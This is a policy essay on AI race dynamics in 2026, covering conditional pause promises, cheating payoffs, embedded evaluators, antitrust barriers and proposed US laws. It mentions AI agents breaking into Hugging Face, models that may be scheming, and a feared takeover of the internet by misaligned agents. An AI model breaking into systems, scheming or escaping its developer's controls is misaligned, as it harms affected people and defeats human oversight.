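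The same argument arises between countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. But an American company also has American rivals close behind it, and waiting six weeks could let them overtake it even if it were well ahead of every Chinese developer.

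## Conditional promises and agreements between companies

A developer that restricts its model alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. A conditional promise, "I will restrict my model if you restrict yours", can remove that disadvantage. If a company is two months ahead, and both it and its nearest rival keep a new model out of their research for six weeks, it will still be about two months ahead. In the earlier invented example, competition raised the developer's threshold for restricting its model from a 20% probability of scheming to 30%. If its rival restricts too, the threshold returns to 20%.

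The two companies still lose something, because their customers have to wait for the new models and a company outside the agreement can catch up. For example, a joint six-week pause would halve the three-month gap between the best closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro if Moonshot kept working at the same pace.

### What makes a promise hold

Both companies need to know when the promise applies. "For 14 days after a training run ends" is a better trigger than "when a model might be scheming", because the end of a training run has a date, while developers disagree about how likely scheming is and none can prove the others wrong. Each company also needs a way to check whether the other is keeping its promise, and a response if it isn't, the obvious one being to stop restricting its own models too.

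Suppose two companies have twelve months left in a race and face the earlier prisoner's dilemma every month. Each gets 6 units a month if both restrict their models and 5 if neither does. If only one restricts, it gets 3 and the other gets 7. Each company promises to restrict for as long as the other does, and permanently stops restricting once it discovers cheating. If both keep the promise, each earns 72 units over the year. The table shows what happens if one of them cheats from the start.

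| Cheating stays hidden for | The cheating company earns | The other company earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 | 56 |
| 6 months | 72 | 48 |
| 8 months | 76 | 44 |
| The whole year | 84 | 36 |

A company that breaks the promise gains 1 unit for each month the breach stays secret and loses 1 for each month after discovery, compared with keeping the promise. Breaking it therefore leaves the company better off only if the breach stays secret for more than half of the remaining time.

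If neither company can observe the other, cheating stays hidden all year. A company then earns 84 rather than 72 by cheating if its rival keeps its promise, and 60 rather than 36 if its rival cheats too. Both companies therefore cheat and earn 60 each, the same as if they had promised nothing. An unobserved promise can still work if the shared danger is large enough to make the race a stag hunt, but only between companies that already trust each other.

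Even a promise that companies can verify gets weaker as the race nears its end. If it takes two months to discover cheating, a company gains by cheating once fewer than four months remain. A rival that expects this has a reason to cheat a little earlier, and if both know the exact end date, this reasoning may lead them to cheat from the start. In Gan's race scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when companies have the least reason to keep their promises.

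False alarms can also end a conditional promise. If there is a 5% chance each month that one company wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the promise has a 54% chance of lasting twelve months. It would survive more mistakes if the response were milder, such as lifting the restriction only until the other company opens its records.

### What companies have put in writing

OpenAI made an unusual promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

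A leading company that believed this promise could take more precautions, because OpenAI would not try to overtake it. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether the leader deserved its help, and a company that distrusts its closest rival can always conclude that the rival is not safety-conscious enough. OpenAI also left the details to case-by-case agreements.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, in April 2025, it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would admit the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

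That last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose two companies both have safeguards of strength 10, and one cuts its own to 6. The other may then go down to 7 but not to 6, and the first company cannot use this to justify a further cut, because its rival still has stronger safeguards. Even so, the less careful company pulls the other down almost to its own level. The clause is also only half of a conditional promise, since it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival is careless but does not commit it to do more when a rival is careful.

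In 2023 Anthropic committed unilaterally to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. It had dropped this pledge by August 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders quoted it back to the company, along with similar pledges by Meta and OpenAI, in a letter that appears in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic blamed a regulatory climate in which national competitiveness had come to take priority over precaution.

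Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals whatever its rivals do. It presents heavier safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. *Time* reported that Anthropic also promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

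Delaying only when ahead makes some sense, because a leader has time to wait, while a company in second place may only fall further behind. But two companies with this policy can't see each other's unreleased models, so each might believe the other was ahead, and then neither would delay. In all of these texts, the company that made the promise decides for itself whether the condition holds.

### From an option to pause to a call to slow down

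In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to make such promises jointly. Its *When AI builds itself*, by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Quartz reports that Anthropic did not offer to pause alone. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would change who was leading without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. A joint pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

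Clark pointed to nuclear diplomacy as a precedent, but the company conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". It added that anyone who quietly continued could take the lead, which is the case in the bottom row of the table above.

In July, employees of the AI companies took up the idea in an open letter. Tim Fist and Saif Khan report on the blog Noahpinion that more than 1,300 people signed it, including staff from every frontier AI company in the United States. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support from their official accounts.

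Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wrote that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. The signers were not asking for an immediate pause, so supporting the letter committed the companies to very little. They could endorse developing a way to slow AI progress without agreeing on when to use it.

The letter started an argument about which game-theory model fits the companies' situation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the leading American companies feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma. He proposed an industry consortium under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some antitrust protection for government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The consortium would pay for outside testing, collect incident reports and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays.

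Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, because when one laboratory stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. He thought the situation had become so dangerous that nobody should do capability research at a frontier laboratory, with or without an agreement. Mowshowitz did not go that far, but wrote that he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier. Rivals carried on when OpenAI and Anthropic later held models back, which gives Irving little support. However, those delays were short and partial, so they are a poor test of what would happen if a leading company stopped altogether.

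On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow the rate at which models gain capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

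Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step is the conditional promise. Amodei noted that some forms of it would be legally difficult and need government support. He gave no figure for the speed limit. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they were, not halting training.

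The Anthropic CEO's rivals agreed quickly, but to different things. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Altman said that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. The day before, he had said OpenAI was considering slowing down, preferably together with the rest of the industry. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details still had to be worked out.

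Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Under Musk's version, companies would give up sales while their internal models kept speeding up the development of the next generation, the part of the race that worried Amodei most.

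None of the three named a trigger or a length of delay, so a company could praise the essay without changing what it does. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump openly rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

### The White House Accord

Two and a half weeks after the essay, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company committed itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

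- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

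The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company can choose its own.

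The accord has little in common with a conditional promise, since each company accepts the four layers whatever the others do and no event obliges any of them to slow down. In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit do not slow the race. The third layer might still become useful later, because companies that already have outside auditors could ask them to check a promise about pace. The auditors would need a wider task than the accord gives them, since confirming that a company's monitoring works does not involve checking when a training run began or what the company did with the finished model.

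### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedding evaluators in companies the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. If two companies both had evaluators, each company could learn whether the other was keeping to a waiting period without seeing the other's secrets.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because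 the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and evaluators at its level of access need approval to publish.

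These terms would probably let METR verify a pause, since its staff could look at internal records and ask colleagues what they were working on. A rival would often have to take METR's word for it. Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its earlier study of the pace of research.

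Some critics doubt that METR's assessment is enough. Developers choose their own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, one of whose founders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A rival deciding whether to hold back its own model might want an evaluator it had helped to choose, even though the funding link does not show that METR's findings are biased.

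Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the flow of internal documents. In the two-company example, if evaluators could check a random tenth of a company's projects each month, a hidden project would run for about seven of the twelve months on average, long enough to make cheating worthwhile. If they could check a quarter, the average would fall to just under four months, and cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

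A conditional promise requires evaluators at every company that makes it. If only Anthropic has them, its rivals can learn whether it is keeping its promise, but it can't learn the same about them. Altman had promised to follow Anthropic's example, but in October Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as its talks went on.

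### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies that can verify each other's restraint may still break the law by agreeing to it. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that companies cannot defend them by showing good reasons. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that a coordinated delay could resemble a limit on output. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it, but public safety arguments tend to fare poorly there too. The writers helped develop a proposal for an antitrust exemption, so they have some reason to stress the danger.

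It is reasonable for antitrust regulators to be suspicious of such agreements. If Anthropic and OpenAI both postponed their next models by six weeks, each could keep selling its current model without having to cut its price or compete with a better one. Much of the harm would fall on customers, who would get no added safety in return if the models had been aligned all along. Outsiders would also find it hard to distinguish such an agreement from one made to protect the companies' profits.

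Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that the companies seemed to be shielding their business from competition, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety and invited the laboratories to bring him their concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for one in his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

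Most of this concerns companies sharing safety information, which is much less risky than agreeing to slow down. Lehane's talks also appear to have been about safety cooperation. Woodward mentioned the government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats as a model, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the guidance does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. That question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection.

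Legal doubt can keep companies from discussing cooperation, let alone agreeing to it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a foreign developer trains its model on the outputs of an American one. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months, longer than a six-week pause would last. A favourable opinion would not protect them from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

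The American Conservative regards pacing as a cartel that would benefit established companies such as Anthropic. This criticism fits costly regulation better than a voluntary slowdown. Rules that are expensive to follow can keep small companies out, whereas a pause that binds only the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up. The leaders might still use meetings about a pause to divide customers or discuss prices, which is a good reason to keep any antitrust exemption narrow.

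### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced such an exemption on 23 July 2026. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information and assistance about serious AI security risks, or that agree to reduce those risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The protection for agreements would cover all the restrictions discussed here, including a joint waiting period before companies use a new model in their research.

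The bill covers risks from foreign theft, weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure. It also covers AI that could substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers. Because the bill refers to the *potential* for such harm, it can apply to a model that may be aligned, and companies would not have to prove that their models were scheming.

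The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. No more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other purpose, which could be hard to show for companies that also profit from the delay. Before starting, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limit. The notice would stay confidential, so the public might not learn that a slowdown was under way.

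Even if the companies proved their good faith, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. A government that feared Chinese competition might argue that a slowdown among American companies would have that effect.

Support for the bill does not necessarily mean support for a slowdown. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention delays. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, does mention delays, but Schiff's own statement is also about theft by China. Google was the only leading AI developer among the endorsers that Schiff's office listed.

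Accounts of the bill's progress in September differ. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reported that it had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year and had sought to add it to the defence bill.

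The bill would permit agreements but would not require companies to keep them. It sets no penalty for a company that signs an agreement and then races in secret, although the companies could write one into their contract. A developer that saw little danger in its own model could also refuse to sign, and the others would then have to decide whether to slow down without it.

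## Laws, subsidies and treaties that put the cost on every developer

A developer that sees little danger in its own model can refuse to join an agreement, but it has to obey a law. A rule that binds every developer equally therefore removes the part of the cost that comes from less careful rivals. In the earlier example, competition raised the cost of a restriction from 2 units to 3. Such a rule would bring it back to 2, the cost of the delayed work itself.

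The public can lose more under a common rule than when one company restricts its model alone, because customers can't switch to another company's unrestricted model. Suppose three developers lose 2 units each, and nobody else does the work their models would have done. If the models are aligned, society gives up 6 units for nothing. If the developers' training methods are so similar that either all three models are scheming or none is, and society would lose 100 units in a disaster, the rule is worthwhile only if the probability of scheming is above 6%.

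### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. The frameworks must also cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, but the company decides how much risk to accept. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

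The EU AI Act has heavier penalties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $67 billion a year. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But these duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point, so it does little to stop a company from using a new model to build the next one before selling either.

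The United States has no federal law of this kind. President Trump signed an order in June that asks developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. But the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

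AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) points out that the June order, a draft bill in Congress and a new Colorado law all dealt with how people use AI and left its development to the companies. A developer under such rules may have to wait before selling a model, but that delay does not grow. The developer can still delegate research to the model the day training ends, so the rules do not slow its internal work, where delays compound.

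### The bills before Congress

Some of the proposals on the table in early December 2026 would reach further into the companies.

| Measure | What developers must do | Does it reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Yes, but it sets no limit |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | Very little before a model goes on the market |
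| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Submit to outside verification, without binding federal standards | An earlier version allowed emergency suspension of development |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Pass government tests and meet government standards | Yes |
| Amodei's principles | Assess risks, accept tests and evaluators, and wait before using new models in research | Yes |
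| OpenAI's principles | Show adequate safeguards before passing a capability limit | Possibly, since the trigger is capability and not release |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations for testing. MONITOR would amount to a licensing system. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three, although FAI, a think tank, reported that an earlier version let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

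The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources they use to develop frontier models. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Violators would face civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

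A developer under SAFE AI could not gain a lead by trusting its model sooner than the regulator allowed. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but its weakness is that most other measures would start only after 18 months, as long as the entire race in the scenario Gan used. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029.

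Trump may not sign a common rule into law. He has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. A common rule would therefore need a good number of Republican votes, and SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor.

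### A waiting period for new models

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress forbid companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this waiting period substantially. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away.

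At the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot, a developer would lose about 27 days of progress from a 60-day wait and about 40 from a 90-day wait. If bottlenecks reduced the loss to a tenth of the wait, it would be six to nine days. Every developer would lose some time, but none could get ahead by ignoring the wait.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates how much time the world would gain from a waiting period. According to the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges.

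The model gives a much smaller effect for Anthropic's other precaution, putting off one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues. This delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. If the model is roughly right, a law that delayed the start of training runs would achieve far less than one that limited what companies do with finished models.

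As Lifland says, the estimates for the waiting period are generous because they assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid the wait by splitting one large upgrade into several small ones, each below the threshold. Someone would also have to check which models a company's researchers were using. Outside auditors might eventually do this; Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them.

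Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal deployment or commercial release when the model presents an unacceptable risk. This goes further than Anthropic's draft bill from October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the draft, the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

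A model with an 11% chance of scheming would probably stay on sale under the October draft, because nobody could show that the harm was imminent. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every sufficiently capable new model, so the regulator does not need to prove anything about the model's goals.

### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises the proposal's two principles. Shared standards would set the limits and adjust them as safety techniques become more trusted and people's own capabilities grow. Each company would also have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its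 models passed a limit.

OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies keep building better models without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. It says that when it paused training of its most capable models, it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards and what part governments would play. Until someone settles those questions, the proposal is weak because each company can interpret the standards for itself.

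OpenAI would define the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much better at research. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from predicting the company's internal code.

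### Taxing or subsidising computing power

A government can also try to change what caution costs by changing the price of chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends *X*<sub>P</sub> on performance and *X*<sub>S</sub> on safety, its performance *P* and safety *S* are

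*P* = *B* × *X*<sub>P</sub><sup>*β*</sup>

*S* = *A* × *X*<sub>S</sub><sup>*α*</sup> / *P*<sup>*θ*</sup>.

*A* and *B* are constants, while *α* and *β* measure how much extra computing power helps safety and performance. *S* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The crucial number is *θ*. A 1% gain in performance lowers *S* by about *θ*%, so a high *θ* means a high safety tax. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. A disaster caused by any developer hurts them all.

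Jensen and colleagues found the developers' best choices by computer. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if

*θ* > *α* / *β*,

and less likely if *θ* is smaller than that.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the dividing line is *θ* = 1, and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, or 80%. Prices then fall, and the developer buys four times as much computing power for both performance and safety, which doubles its performance. If *θ* is 0.5, its odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%. If *θ* is 2, they fall to 2 to 1, or 67%, even though it uses four times as much computing power on safety. With two such developers running separate risks, the chance that neither causes a disaster rises from 64% to 72% if *θ* is 0.5 and falls to 44% if *θ* is 2.

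A tax on computing power would make the race safer only in the second case. Developers would pay the tax and pass some of it on to customers. Nobody has measured *θ* for current models. UK AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor suggests that *θ* is above zero, but doesn't show whether it has passed the dividing line.

In the model, a government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one developer a large enough subsidy. Once the other developers cannot compete, the subsidised one can shift its resources from speed to safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it makes the developer more powerful without freeing it from competition. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that profits from every further gain in performance might keep prioritising speed even without competitors.

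Jensen and colleagues find that government support for the most careful developer usually makes a disaster less likely if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors believe. If it is only somewhat more worried than they are, the support often makes a disaster more likely. Officials would have to tell these cases apart, which is hard when nearly every leading company says it takes safety seriously. They would also have trouble ensuring that a company used subsidized chips for safety, since the same chips can train a stronger model.

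A government could instead compensate developers for the business they lose by restricting a model. In the example at the start, a payment of 1 unit would offset the business lost to rivals, without requiring anything of those rivals. But the payments could be large. On the earlier rough estimates, a month without any recent models on sale would cost Anthropic between $450 million and more than $2 billion. If the model turned out to be aligned, taxpayers would have spent that much to delay customers' access to it by a month.

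### How many companies should compete

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in a working paper described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety as they race to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous. As in Tan's model, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of winning is negative.

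Restricting computing power can backfire in this model, especially when there are few firms, because it leaves each firm with fewer resources to put into safety as well as capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that put safety before speed could also help by offering a safer route to the technology and encouraging private firms to be more careful.

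In both models, a blanket tax on computing power is risky unless the government knows quite a lot about the race. Outcomes are also better with fewer or less evenly matched competitors, as is generally true in *Racing to the Precipice*. Neither model includes what customers lose when a few companies control the market. If the AI systems are aligned, high prices and slow improvement are a loss with no safety gain to offset it.

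### Making developers pay for harm

Liability lets a developer decide whether to restrict its model but raises *s*, the share of the harm it would bear. A company that trusted its own evidence that the model was aligned could leave it unrestricted, and would pay if it was wrong. Unlike a mandate, liability costs a developer little if its model is aligned.

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a restriction costs $2 billion and the company is worth $200 billion. If a scheming model could do $200 billion of damage and courts would make the company pay for all of it, the company should restrict the model when the probability of scheming is above 1%. If the damage could reach $2 trillion, the company could still lose only $200 billion, so its threshold stays at 1% while society's falls to 0.1%. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Governments usually address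 this problem for drivers by requiring insurance, but insurers may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

Existing liability law depends on fault. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants to keep that standard, which holds companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. He adds that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Under a fault standard, a developer whose model passed all the usual tests might persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care, even though those tests can hardly rule out scheming.

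The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. If victims did not have to prove carelessness, developers could no longer use clean test results as a defence and would have more reason to worry about what the tests had missed. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another draft, from a House Democrat, that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

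Legislators have so far been cautious about large penalties. In a commentary defending state legislation, LawAI notes that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, both bar private lawsuits and cap fines at a level unlikely to ruin a company. Barring private lawsuits protects developers from frivolous claims, but fines that a company can easily afford add almost nothing to *s*.

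### Developers the rule does not reach

A common rule can still cause *leakage*, where activity moves to developers or countries the rule doesn't cover. Restricted developers are then back at a competitive disadvantage, now to those outside the rule, and the danger may move elsewhere.

Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by 2 months, which is between a sixth and a third of that lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models on sale by three months, and a 2-month delay would use up two-thirds of that gap. The delay to the later milestone, 3.5 to 5 months, would use up all of it.

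Open-weight models can also escape these laws, because once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without approval steps or other limits, and no regulator can recall it. Congress has considered only a narrow response. The China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, according to MeriTalk, but any private customer could still switch to them.

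Export controls on chips are meant to slow foreign rivals so that the domestic leader can wait without falling behind. Chipmakers such as Nvidia lose sales, and Chinese developers get less computing power at higher prices. If *θ* is high, widening the gap between competitors lets the leader take more precautions. The same logic favours subsidising the more productive developer in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Amodei wants the United States to keep these controls in place, and he asks Congress for three more bills on chips.

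Export controls don't stop every restricted chip from reaching China. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply such chips to China. The case has led members of both parties to push for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

### Whether an American slowdown is enough

Amodei writes that AI's risks can never fall to zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. His plan includes coordination with China, and in a footnote he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the legislation he outlines is domestic, and Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United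 States would probably be enough.

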